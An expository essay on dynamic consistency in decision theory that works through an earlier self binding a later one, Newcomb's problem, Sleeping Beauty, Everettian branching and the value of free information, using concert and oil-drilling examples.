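# Dynamic Consistency When the Later Self Knows More

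## What does it mean for an earlier self to bind a later one?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring about. Dynamic choice theory is the part that deals with choices spread over time, where an agent plans, something happens, and the agent acts later. One of its main requirements, dynamic consistency, is that the plan an agent judges best beforehand should still be the one it judges best when the time comes to carry it out. For convenience, writers on the subject call the agent the "earlier self" when it plans and the "later self" when it acts, but the requirement does not depend on treating them as two people.

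### A choice in two stages

Suppose a concert organiser has to choose between a park and a hall for Saturday's concert. The park earns her $1,000 if the weather is fine and nothing if it rains. The hall earns her $500 either way. She will hear a forecast on Friday morning and must choose by that evening. On Monday she gives probability 0.3 to a bad forecast followed by rain, 0.1 to a bad forecast followed by fine weather, 0.1 to a good forecast followed by rain, and 0.5 to a good forecast followed by fine weather.

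The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If every extra dollar matters equally to the organiser, dollars can stand in for utility. Fine weather has probability 0.6 on Monday, so the park is worth $600 and the hall $500. If she had to choose at once, she would choose the park.

On Friday the forecast is bad. The usual rule for revising probabilities is conditionalization, which sets the new probabilities equal to the old ones given what the agent has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. The organiser first sets to zero the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes, here the two with a good forecast. She then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. Her 0.3 for a bad forecast with rain and 0.1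 for a bad forecast with fine weather become 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their ratio at three to one. The park is now worth $250 and the hall $500, so she chooses the hall.

On Monday the organiser favoured the park, and on Friday she did something else. If we compare only acts, she can answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that she knew more on Friday. But she could see on Monday that a forecast was coming, and she could have decided then what to do in either case. A conditional decision is a rule that assigns an act to each piece of information the later self might have when it chooses. The organiser has four such rules to pick from.

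| Conditional decision | Expected earnings, judged on Monday |
|---|---|
| Hall if the forecast is bad, park if it is good | $700 |
| Park whatever the forecast | $600 |
| Hall whatever the forecast | $500 |
| Park if the forecast is bad, hall if it is good | $400 |

The earlier self's plan is the conditional decision it judges best. Her plan is to use the hall after a bad forecast and the park after a good one, and on Friday she follows it. On Monday, the possibility of a bad forecast adds $200 to her expected earnings if she would then use the hall (0.4 × $500) and $100 if she would then use the park (0.1 × $1,000). When the bad forecast arrives, conditionalization divides both figures by 0.4, which gives $500 and $250. Dividing both by the same positive number cannot change which is larger, so the hall is still better. The argument also requires that her earnings after a bad forecast do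 not depend on what she would have done after a good one, which is true in this example.

The later self's greater knowledge does not by itself justify departing from the plan, because the plan already provides for everything she might learn. This leaves open whether a later self can ever have a good reason to depart from such a plan, and whether the plan binds her at all if she has one.

### Wishing, forcing and requiring

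"Bind" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, the earlier self only wishes that the later one would act a certain way. On Monday the organiser hopes she will not be stubborn on Friday, but her hope does not affect what happens then.

In causal binding, the earlier self makes the later one do what the earlier one wants, or at least penalises it for doing otherwise. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but feared that their singing would lure him into danger, so he told his companions to tie him to the mast and resist his attempts to get free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) distinguishes such force from the milder method of arranging incentives, such as a retirement fund that charges a heavy penalty for early withdrawals. The organiser could similarly put money in escrow by giving a friend $1,000 on Monday, which the friend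 keeps if she uses the park after a bad forecast.

The price of binding is the most an earlier self would pay to replace the later self's own conditional decision with the plan. Suppose the organiser knows that she is stubborn and expects to choose the park on Friday whatever the forecast. Her plan is worth $700 and her predicted behaviour $600, so on Monday she would pay up to $100 to have the plan carried out. The price is zero for an organiser who will respond sensibly to the forecast.

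It also matters whether she binds herself to a conditional decision or to a single act. Signing a non-refundable contract for the park on Monday would leave even the sensible organiser with an expected $600 instead of $700, because she could no longer act on the forecast.

Authority differs from both wishing and forcing. A plan has authority if the later self is rationally required to follow it even when nothing forces it to. Testing whether a plan has authority requires a case where the later self can abandon the plan without penalty. Ulysses at the mast is not such a case, because the rope holds him there whatever rationality requires. The escrow is not one either, because an organiser who stands to lose $1,000 has an ordinary reason on Friday to keep to her plan.

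Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle concerns whether an intention alone can bind a later self. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it without drinking. Kavka rules out side bets, hypnotists and other causal means of binding yourself. By the afternoon, drinking would only make you ill. Yet if you foresee that you will not drink, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to, and without that intention you do not get the million.

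David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that someone who did well to adopt the plan of drinking is rationally required to drink. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, a rational agent deliberates in the way that best serves its concerns, and agents who can stick to a good plan do better in such cases than agents who reconsider at each step. Many others find it absurd that rationality could require anyone to swallow poison for no further benefit. Both camps can agree that at midnight you would wish that your later self were going to drink, and would gladly pay to make sure of it. They disagree only about whether the earlier self's plan has authority over the later self.

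### Why the selves might disagree

The oldest formal treatment of a conflict between selves concerns changed tastes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person spreading a fixed stock of consumption over time. At time τ, the person values a consumption path by adding up the utility of consumption at every date t, each multiplied by a weight λ(t − τ) that depends on how far off the date is, so the weights shift as τ advances. Strotz proved that the plan that is best at the start remains best whenever the person reconsiders it only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means discounting all future dates at a constant rate. With such a weighting, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

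A person who weights a reward d days away by 1/(1 + d), which economists call hyperbolic discounting, can reverse a preference as the rewards get closer. Suppose the choice is between $100 on day 10 and $150 on day 11. On day 0 the two are worth about 9.1 and 12.5, so the person plans to wait. On day 10 they are worth 100 and 75, so the person takes the $100. If the weight were 0.9 to the power d, the larger reward would be worth 1.35 times the smaller one however far away the pair was, and the preference would never reverse.

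Strotz deliberately left out risk and uncertainty, so his consumer learns nothing new and breaks the plan even when every expectation about future wants and means has come true. Strotz gave the earlier plan no authority of its own, and thought it irrational to keep obeying a plan merely because it was the best one when viewed from an earlier date. But he thought it rational for the earlier self to causally restrict the later one's choices, even at a cost. He admitted to having his own academic salary paid over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. If no such restriction is available, he advises choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow, a policy that later writers call sophisticated choice.

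Strotz wondered why people do not bind themselves more often. He answered that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open. The concert organiser's contract for the park is a small example of how an earlier self can lose a lot by binding a later one to an act when more information is coming.

Changed tastes can be set aside from here on, because the consistency axioms assume that the agent's preferences among outcomes stay constant. There is a good reason for the assumption. When tastes change, the selves want different things, and it is no surprise that they choose differently. Strotz went so far as to write that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and he compared the problem to that of brothers who take turns at controlling a family estate. Asking whose plan should prevail is then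 much like asking whose interests should count for more. If the selves want the same outcomes, a disagreement between them is more puzzling, and it is more plausible that one of them is making a mistake. (Constant tastes can cause trouble of their own. Someone who prefers job A to job B, B to C and C to A has no best option to plan for, and a series of trades can take that person's money. The axioms exclude such preferences as well.)

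New information can also put the earlier and later selves in conflict, but only if the agent changes her conditional decision about what to do given that news. Acting differently after news may simply be what the plan prescribed, as it was for the organiser. Economists often group new information with changed tastes, though the resemblance is superficial. Shefrin (2025), for example, applies the term "dynamic inconsistency" both to people who keep putting off a task and to people who decide in advance which risks they will accept and then change their minds as events unfold. For news to cause a conflict, some feature of the organiser's case must be absent. The agent might dislike bets with unknown probabilities so much that a rule that looked attractive on Monday looks bad once some of the uncertainty is resolved. Or the payoff after one piece of news might depend on what the agent would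 have done after another.

The two selves can also disagree because the later one has lost information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example of Derek Parfit's in which you wake in hospital after a drug has wiped out your recent memory. Either you had a ten-hour operation yesterday or you face a nine-hour one tomorrow, and you cannot tell which. Philosophers usually use the example to show that people want their pains to be in the past, but it also shows a limit of conditionalization. If the operation did take place, you were certain of it yesterday and are uncertain today. Conditionalization cannot turn certainty back into doubt, because scaling up a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

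An agent who forgets also has fewer conditional decisions available, because she can act only on what she knows when she chooses. An organiser who will have forgotten the forecast by Friday evening cannot carry out "hall if bad, park if good", so her best option is the park, for $600.

A person can also lack information about who, where or when she is. Philosophers call beliefs about these things self-locating. Someone might know every event of a week in advance, including that she will be woken on Monday and again on Tuesday with no memory of the first waking, and still not know on waking which day it is. Her uncertainty on Tuesday is about her place in the week, not about what the world is like, and she had no corresponding uncertainty to revise on Sunday, when she made her plan.

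### Causal and evidential decision theory

The term "expected utility" has been ambiguous so far. An act can influence the probability of an outcome, or it can merely be a sign of the outcome, and decision theorists disagree about which relation should count. Robert Nozick drew attention to the disagreement in 1969 with a problem he credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. You know that a reliable predictor has already forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted you would take that box alone.

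| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory values an act by how good an outcome one should expect after learning that one does it. It weights each outcome by its probability given the act, a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* traces to Richard Jeffrey. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only the opaque box.

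Causal decision theory values an act by what it would cause. In David Lewis's version, the agent considers each hypothesis about how outcomes depend causally on its present acts and weights the results by the hypotheses' probabilities, without treating the act as evidence for any of them. The prediction has already been made, so the choice cannot affect it. If the agent assigns probability p to the million being there, the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000 and both boxes together are worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

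Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot decide between the theories. The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case in which irrationality pays.

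Newcomb's problem also creates a conflict between an earlier self and a later one, even though her tastes stay the same, she learns nothing new about the boxes and she forgets nothing. Suppose a causal decision theorist could bind herself to take one box the day before the predictor makes the forecast, and the predictor would notice. Binding herself would then help cause the million to be there. She expects $990,000 on average if she binds herself, compared with $11,000 if she doesn't, because she would then take both boxes. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to bind herself. By the next day, the only change is that her choice can no longer influence the forecast. An evidential decision theorist would pay nothing to bind herself, because she would take one box anyway.

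Defenders of causal decision theory can grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the position, that in Newcomb's problem it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, and still maintain that taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose. On this view, an agent should be willing to pay a great deal to bind her later self, even though the plan has no authority over that later self.

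## What do the consistency axioms say, and why conditional decisions?

Someone who would give up something of value to bind her later self expects that self to do something she disagrees with. The simplest consistency axiom rules out such sacrifices. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, stated an axiom of this kind in the 2011 blog post *Anthropic Decision Theory III*. Under his axiom, if an agent has the same knowledge and preferences at two times, the earlier version will never give up anything of value to change the later version's decision.

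Armstrong defended the axiom by arguing that people who break it can be exploited. If someone's preferences are going to change predictably, a trader can buy something from her before the change and sell it back to her for more afterwards. This argument requires the change to be predictable. On Monday the concert organiser expects a concert in the park to earn $600. By Friday evening she will expect either $250 or about $833, depending on the forecast. Weighted by 0.4 and 0.6, these average $600, so a trader who knows no more than she does cannot count on profiting from her change of mind.

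### The objection from new information

Armstrong wanted the axiom for the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman in an experiment wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A drug erases her memory of the first waking. At each waking she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, before the experiment, she can work out the most she would want her later selves to pay, and Armstrong inferred from his axiom that they would buy at any price below that.

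A reader objected in the comments that "they have information she doesn't." The reader imagined a world that contains a trillion person-days if Beauty wakes once, and one more if she wakes twice. Someone who learns she is Beauty on the day before the experiment has almost no evidence about the coin, since there is one such day either way. Someone who learns she is Beauty on a day during the experiment should favour tails by about two to one, because there are two such days under tails. On this reasoning, Beauty can sensibly choose differently once she is awake. The reader conceded that some people reject this way of assigning probabilities, and added a case that doesn't rely on it. If Beauty rolls a die at each waking, her chance of rolling at least one six is 1/6 under heads and 11/36 under tails.

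If the reader is right, Armstrong's axiom does not cover the case he wanted it for, because Beauty's knowledge on waking differs from her knowledge on Sunday. Later selves nearly always know something that earlier selves did not, so an axiom restricted to agents with the same knowledge would rarely apply.

A commenter proposed a better axiom in reply. If an agent has the same preferences at two times, her earlier self will never give up anything of value to change her later self's conditional decision, which the commenter defined as "the mapping from information to decision". Under this axiom, the organiser cannot excuse a departure from her plan merely by pointing to the forecast. Beauty has even less excuse. If her wakings all feel the same, her conditional decision has a single entry, what to do on waking, which she could consider on Sunday as well as later.

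Dropping the condition of equal knowledge altogether creates a new problem. Suppose the organiser hears a bad forecast on Friday morning and knows she will forget it by evening. Her evening self will choose the park, which is the best choice without a forecast. In the morning she expects $250 from the park and $500 from the hall, so she would pay up to $250 to make her evening self choose the hall. She breaks the revised axiom even though her preferences are constant and she is making no mistake. The axiom should therefore apply only when the earlier self has no relevant information that the later self will lack.

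Armstrong also extended his original axiom to copies of an agent. If two copies have the same knowledge and preferences, neither will give up anything valuable to change the other's decision. In some cases nobody exists beforehand to make a plan, because the coin determines how many copies are created. Armstrong offered two alternative axioms for these cases. We can imagine an extra copy with the same information and require that it would not pay to change what the others do. Or we can require identical agents to decide as a single agent would if it controlled all their decisions at once.

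### From a ban on paying to an ability to commit

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, recast the principle as an assumption that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its future copy does not remember the commitment or has different preferences. The methods he lists include leaving money in escrow, making a public commitment, tying oneself to the mast and, for agents with access to their own decision algorithms, rewiring oneself. An agent might also decide to become a consistent person and make the effort to do so. On Sunday, Beauty can commit her Monday and Tuesday selves, but her Monday self cannot use any of these methods to commit her Tuesday self, who would not remember the commitment.

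The important change is that Armstrong's 2017 assumption is that an agent can bind her later self, whereas his 2011 axiom ruled out her paying to do so. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who would pay up to $979,000 to make herself take one box violates the 2011 axiom, because neither her preferences nor her knowledge of the boxes changes. She satisfies the 2017 assumption as long as she has some way of binding herself.

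The later version suits Armstrong's practical purpose. He claims that agents who follow his theory secure certain gains, without claiming that the theory is ideal. But most of his methods are forms of causal binding, so they leave open whether a plan has authority. That question arises only for an agent who simply decides to be consistent, and Gauthier and McClennen disagree with their critics about it in the toxin puzzle.

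The exception for different preferences also covers more than changes of taste. Armstrong imagines two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they want different things, although each would describe his preferences in the same words. Copies of a selfish agent differ in the same way, because each wants everything for itself.

### The economists' version

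Economists arrive at the conditional form differently. They define an act as a function that assigns a payoff to every possible state of the world, so a conditional decision counts as a single act. Here are three of the organiser's acts, with her Monday probabilities in the column headings.

| Act | Bad forecast, rain (0.3) | Bad forecast, fine (0.1) | Good forecast, rain (0.1) | Good forecast, fine (0.5) |
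|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall if bad, park if good | $500 | $500 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Park whatever the forecast | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Hall whatever the forecast | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, states the axiom for two acts f and g that give the same payoffs outside some event E. Dynamic consistency requires that the agent prefer f to g beforehand if and only if she prefers f to g after learning that E has occurred. In the organiser's case, E is a bad forecast, f is her plan, and g is the park whatever the forecast. The axiom applies because f and g give the same payoffs after a good forecast. She satisfies it, preferring f both on Monday, by $700 to $600, and after a bad forecast, by $500 to $250. The axiom does not constrain her Monday preference for the park over the hall in this way, because the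 payoffs of those two acts also differ after a good forecast.

Galanis treats the axiom's two directions separately. The first requires the agent to keep her earlier preferences after the news, and the second requires that she already held her later preferences before it. He proves, given some background assumptions, that the second direction holds if and only if the agent always prefers more information to less. Intuitively, someone who expects news to make her choose badly, by her present standards, has a reason to avoid the news.

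Economists usually pair dynamic consistency with consequentialism, a principle unrelated to the moral theory of that name. It requires that an agent's preferences after learning E depend only on what she has learned. They must not depend on her earlier plan, the payoffs she has missed or what would have happened in events that did not occur. Galanis distinguishes this from a weaker axiom, conditional preference, under which an agent who knows that E has occurred is indifferent between acts that give the same payoffs within E. An organiser who favours the hall after a bad forecast only if the hall had been her plan could satisfy conditional preference, but she violates consequentialism. Anyone who thinks a plan has authority simply because the agent adopted it must therefore reject consequentialism or limit its scope.

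An expected-utility maximiser who conditionalizes satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. People who dislike unknown probabilities, as in Ellsberg's urn problems, have to give up one or the other.

### An agent who expects to branch

On the many-worlds (or Everett) interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch, and the person who made the measurement has a later self in every branch. Each branch has a weight, which ordinary quantum mechanics treats as the probability of that result under the Born rule. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, a draft of a chapter published in 2010, David Wallace set out to prove that a rational agent who believed in branching would have to treat the weights as probabilities when choosing between bets. One of his axioms is a version of dynamic consistency.

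Suppose the agent performs an act U and branches, and the later self in each branch then chooses between two acts, V and V′, which may differ from branch to branch. If every later self prefers its V, the agent must prefer U followed by the Vs to U followed by the V′s. Wallace's formal version has two clauses. If every later self likes its V at least as much as its V′, the agent must like U followed by the Vs at least as much as U followed by the V′s. If at least one later self also strictly prefers its V, the agent's preference must also be strict. Wallace leaves out "null" branches, whose contents make no difference to the agent's preferences.

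The list of Vs is a conditional decision, with an act for each branch the agent might find herself in. Wallace uses the axiom to infer the earlier self's indifference from that of her later selves. Suppose one bet pays if a particle's spin is up, another pays the same if it is down, and the two results have equal weight. After either bet, the agent's later selves do not care whether someone erases the record of the spin, so the axiom requires that she not care beforehand. Once the record is erased, the two bets result in the same physical state, so she must be indifferent between them.

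Wallace defends the axiom by arguing that decisions take time to carry out, so someone whose preferences did not stay consistent over that time could not act on her deliberations. He accepts that people have local conflicts with themselves, as when someone asks a friend not to let him order a third glass of wine. He also grants that it would be callous but not irrational to copy yourself, send the copy on a disagreeable task and take steps to stop it shirking. But an agent in an Everettian universe branches trillions of times a second, and Wallace thinks conflict on that scale would make agency impossible.

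Kent (2013), in *One world versus many*, replies that people's values change, partly because of their earlier decisions, so real agents constantly break the axiom. This is a good reply to Wallace's claim about agency, but it does not count against an axiom restricted to agents with constant preferences.

Kent also describes an agent who judges an option by how well she fares at some percentile of her branches, say the 10th, instead of by the average. Suppose we offer her money to stand in a radiation field that carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each second. After one second she is dead in only 0.01% of her branches by weight, so at the 10th percentile she is alive and richer, and she accepts. After an hour she would be dead in about 30% of them, so she would refuse to commit to an hour. Yet she would accept each of the 3,600 seconds if we offered them one at a time. Kent admits that such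 examples give the axiom some motivation, but he thinks the strategy is defensible for ordinary, well-separated decisions. The example seems to help Wallace more than Kent, because the agent ends up taking a risk that she rejects when she considers it as a whole.

Kent's best example is an agent who thinks it would be good to have a king and a beggar among his future selves, for the sake of diversity. He knows that if he finds himself the beggar, he will try to become a king, because his own misery will then matter more to him than diversity. *Has the Born rule been proven?* (2009) contains a similar case, an "Egalitarian" with a concern that none of his descendants share. People often care about things they know their future selves will not, and we do not usually call them irrational. It is also unclear whether the beggar's preferences have changed. He and his earlier self may each want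 comfort for himself, as Armstrong's nationalists each want victory for "my country".

Mandolesi (2017), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argues that Wallace's axiom combines a principle about preferences over time with one about preferences at a single time. If an act U causes no branching, only the first principle applies, and the axiom requires only that the agent rank V against V′ after U as she ranked U-then-V against U-then-V′ before it. This already follows from another of Wallace's axioms, under which preferences depend only on the final physical state, because U followed by V leads to the same final state whether she judges it before or after U.

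The consistency axiom adds the principle that if an act is better in every branch, it is better overall. Mandolesi calls this principle branch independence. It concerns how an agent should combine the interests of several branches at one time. In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics II* (2018), he says that Wallace has justified the part of the axiom about time but has not explained why preferences in one branch must not take account of the others. The agent who wants a king and a beggar rejects branch independence, so Wallace cannot answer him by arguing that deliberation takes time.

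The economists' axioms contain a similar mixture. Together, dynamic consistency, consequentialism and conditional preference restrict the organiser's Monday preferences, even when these are considered on their own. After a bad forecast she must not care what she would have done after a good one, so on Monday her preference between the hall and the park for a bad forecast must be the same whatever she intends for a good one. Her figures satisfy this. For a bad forecast, the hall is better by $100 whether she intends the park for a good one ($700 against $600) or the hall ($500 against $400). An agent whose Monday preferences lacked this independence would have to break one of the axioms, even if she did not object to the idea that preferences should be stable over time.

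### Plans that an agent could choose but not carry out

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) asks what consistency means for causal decision theory (CDT) when no relevant information arrives between one choice and the next. He later endorsed a commenter's rewording of this restriction, that the agent learns nothing unexpected along the way. He defines a plan as any list of acts, one for each point where the agent chooses. A plan is choosable if the agent could rationally pick it in a hypothetical choice among all the plans. It is implementable if, at each point, she could rationally choose the act on the list.

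A natural principle is that every choosable plan is implementable. According to Schwarz, the most popular principle in the literature is instead that if a plan is choosable at the start, its continuation is choosable at any later point after the agent has carried out the earlier parts. This continuation principle applies even if it was irrational for her to carry out those parts.

Schwarz illustrates the difference with a variant of Newcomb's problem, adapted from Arif Ahmed. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. The agent may toss a coin to decide, and the predictor can foresee the toss but not the result. Before opening the box, she must bet on whether the predictor foresaw how many boxes she took. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that the prediction was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that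 it was wrong.

Suppose she could settle both stages at once. Taking one box and betting that the prediction was right would earn her $125. But if she expected to do that, she would believe that the $100 was already in the box, and she could then get $175 by taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong. The only choosable plan is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which earns $75 on average. If she faces the stages separately, Schwarz argues, then under an attractive version of causal decision theory she will take one box and then bet that the prediction was right, which guarantees her $125. So the choosable plan is not implementable. The continuation principle still holds, because it applies to the bet only after she has tossed the coin.

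The organiser makes only one later choice, so there are no earlier parts for her to have carried out and the two principles coincide.

### Two roles for information

Switching to conditional decisions only partly answers the objection that the later self knows more, because information has two roles in a choice. It is an input to the organiser's rule, which assigns an action to each forecast. It is also evidence about which possibility is actual, so it changes how she should weigh the outcomes. When the earlier self chooses among rules, she accounts for the first role, but this leaves open whether to judge the rules by her earlier weights or her later ones.

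In the original concert example the choice of weights makes no difference, because both sets favour the hall after a bad forecast. But suppose a sponsor who can reliably tell what the organiser would do offers to pay her an extra $500 after a good forecast, but only if she would have used the park after a bad one. On Monday, always using the park is now worth $900, which is the original $600 plus a 0.6 chance of $500. Using the hall after a bad forecast and the park after a good one is still worth $700. She therefore plans to use the park in either case.

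On Friday the forecast is bad. The sponsor will pay nothing whatever she does, and the hall is worth $500 and the park $250. She wants the same things as on Monday and has the same rules to compare, but she now gives a good forecast probability zero. The plan did provide for a bad forecast, but she can complain that it requires her to give up $250 for a bonus she knows she will not get.

The economists' version of dynamic consistency does not apply here, because the two rules now give different payoffs after a good forecast. Under consequentialism, the organiser should choose the hall, because the bonus is tied to an event that did not occur. The revised version of Armstrong's axiom does apply. She violates it if she expects to choose the hall, because on Monday she would pay to change that choice.

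The revision therefore makes the axiom much more demanding. Armstrong's original version covered only selves with the same knowledge, whereas the revised one requires two selves to agree about a rule even when they have good reason to weigh its outcomes differently. The revised version also doesn't specify which self should change its preference. The organiser could satisfy it either by keeping to the park on Friday or by no longer wanting, on Monday, to bind herself.

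### The price of binding

The price of binding measures these disagreements in dollars. With the sponsor's offer, the price is $200, because on Monday the organiser expects $900 from her plan and $700 from the rule she would follow if left alone. The revised axiom amounts to the claim that the price is zero whenever preferences stay the same.

A positive price does not by itself show that the later self would choose badly. The stubborn organiser's price was $100 because she would ignore good evidence on Friday, but the $200 price arises even though the organiser makes the best choice she can by her Friday probabilities.

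The price cannot be negative if the power to bind changes nothing else, because the plan is by definition the rule that the earlier self judges best. This condition fails for Schwarz's agent. If she can settle both stages at once, there is an even chance that the predictor has left the box empty, and she earns $50 less on average than she would without that power.

If the organiser binds herself to the park on Monday and hears a bad forecast on Friday, her later self would pay up to $250 to get out of it. That $250 and her $200 from Monday come from the same preferences but different probabilities, so we cannot tell which self is right by checking which sum is larger.

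## When does learning leave the plan and the later choice in agreement?

Before the sponsor made an offer, the concert organiser's Friday choice matched her Monday plan, and she would not have paid to bind herself to the plan. Whatever the figures, the same agreement holds for anyone whose decision has a certain structure, which a decision about drilling for oil illustrates.

A prospector thinks there is a 0.3 probability of oil under a field. Drilling earns her $100 million if there is oil and loses her $40 million if there is none. A free test comes back positive 80% of the time when there is oil and 10% of the time when there is none. Her probabilities for the four combinations of oil and test result are as follows.

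| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| No oil | 0.07 | 0.63 |

Drilling after a positive test adds 0.24 × 100 − 0.07 × 40, or $21.2 million, to the value of her plan. Drilling after a negative test adds 0.06 × 100 − 0.63 × 40, or −$19.2 million. Not drilling adds nothing. Drilling whatever the result is worth $2 million, and drilling only after a positive test is worth $21.2 million. She can find this second plan by considering each result separately, because what she does after a negative test doesn't change the $21.2 million that drilling adds after a positive one.

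### Choosing term by term

Let E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ be the pieces of news an agent might receive, and suppose that they form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true. A conditional decision assigns an act aᵢ to each Eᵢ. Its value beforehand is

V = P(E₁) × EU(a₁ | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × EU(aₙ | Eₙ),

where EU(aᵢ | Eᵢ) is the expected utility of aᵢ under probabilities conditional on Eᵢ. Suppose that each term depends only on its own act. Putting a better act into one term then raises the total and leaves the other terms alone, so the best rule has the best act in every term.

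A later self who learns Eᵢ and conditionalizes will rank her acts by EU(aᵢ | Eᵢ). The earlier self multiplies this quantity by P(Eᵢ), which doesn't change the ranking, as in the organiser's case. The later self therefore picks the act that the plan assigns to Eᵢ, and the earlier self gains nothing by binding her conditional decision. After a positive test, the prospector's probability of oil is 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77, and drilling has an expected value of about $68 million. After a negative test, her probability is about 0.09, and drilling has an expected loss of about $28 million.

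If two acts tie after some piece of news, the later self may choose the one the plan left out, but the earlier self loses nothing by it. If the earlier self gave some news probability zero, that news adds nothing to the plan's expected utility, whatever act the plan assigns to it, so the argument does not determine what to do if the news arrives anyway.

Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, require agreement in only one direction. A plan that was acceptable at the start must stay acceptable as the agent carries it out, but a plan she once rejected may become acceptable. Suppose someone cannot rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, and still could not if the Paris salary were slightly lower. She can take the Paris job today at the full salary, or wait and then choose between Rome and Paris at the lower salary. Waiting in order to take the lower-paid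 Paris job is a bad plan today, because she could have the full salary. Once she has waited, she has no reason to think the lower-paid Paris job is worse than the one in Rome.

We check for agreement by asking each self which rule it would pick if its choice were final. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, points out that the question has to be hypothetical, because if the earlier self really committed, the later one would have nothing to choose.

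Like the organiser with her contract for the park, the prospector would lose by committing to an act before the test. The best act she could commit to is drilling, which is worth $2 million, so the commitment would cost her $19.2 million in expectation. The objection that the later self knows more is therefore sound against commitments of this kind. But a contract to drill only after a positive test would cost her nothing. Whether plans have authority does not matter here, because she will carry hers out even if she thinks that having made a plan yesterday gives her no reason to follow it today.

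### Free information

The $19.2 million is also the most the prospector would pay for the test. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering A. J. Ayer's puzzle about betting on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given that fact and much more evidence. Ayer asked why we should prefer to base our bet on the second probability if each is correct relative to its evidence.

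Good's theorem concerns an agent who maximises expected utility and can learn, at no cost, which member of a partition is true. If she will conditionalize on what she learns, learning before she chooses has at least as much expected utility as choosing at once.

To prove this, let a* be the act she would choose without waiting to learn. After any news Eᵢ she can still choose a*, so the act she does choose has at least as high an expected utility given Eᵢ. Weighting both expected utilities by P(Eᵢ) and summing over all possible news gives the value of learning before choosing and the value of a*, so the first is at least as high as the second. Learning is strictly better if some news with positive probability would leave a* no longer among her best acts. If the prospector had begun with a probability of 0.7 for oil, she would still have given it 0.34 after a negative test, which is enough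 to make drilling worthwhile, so the test would have been worth nothing to her.

Ramsey proved this result before Good did, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990), a note he wrote before his death in 1930. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931. Good also applied the theorem to evidence that an agent already has. Consulting one's own records is also an observation, so it is worth doing when it is free.

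In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the proof to a choice of tax policy. Suppose a government wants only to maximise the country's total income after tax. Giving each state the tax regime that is best for that state will do at least as well as imposing one regime on them all.

They also separate out the part of the theorem they think nobody can dispute. Under their principle of Conditionality, a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can freely do so. She can then choose any rule from answers to acts, including "drill either way" and "drill in neither case", so she keeps her original options and may gain better ones. She need not learn the answer herself, since a computer could apply the rule for her. Good's theorem also requires that the later self, left alone with the answer, will choose the act that the best rule assigns to it, and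 the term-by-term argument shows that she will.

Pettigrew (2024) observes in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that, by the same reasoning, evidence is worthless to someone who can already choose any of the conditional acts. If the prospector can tell an engineer to run the test and drill only if the result is positive, she gains nothing by waiting to see it.

Under Good's theorem, the losses from learning cannot outweigh the gains when the agent weights both by her own probabilities, but she can still end up worse off. With probability 0.06, there is oil and the test misses it, so the prospector forgoes the $100 million she would have earned by drilling at once.

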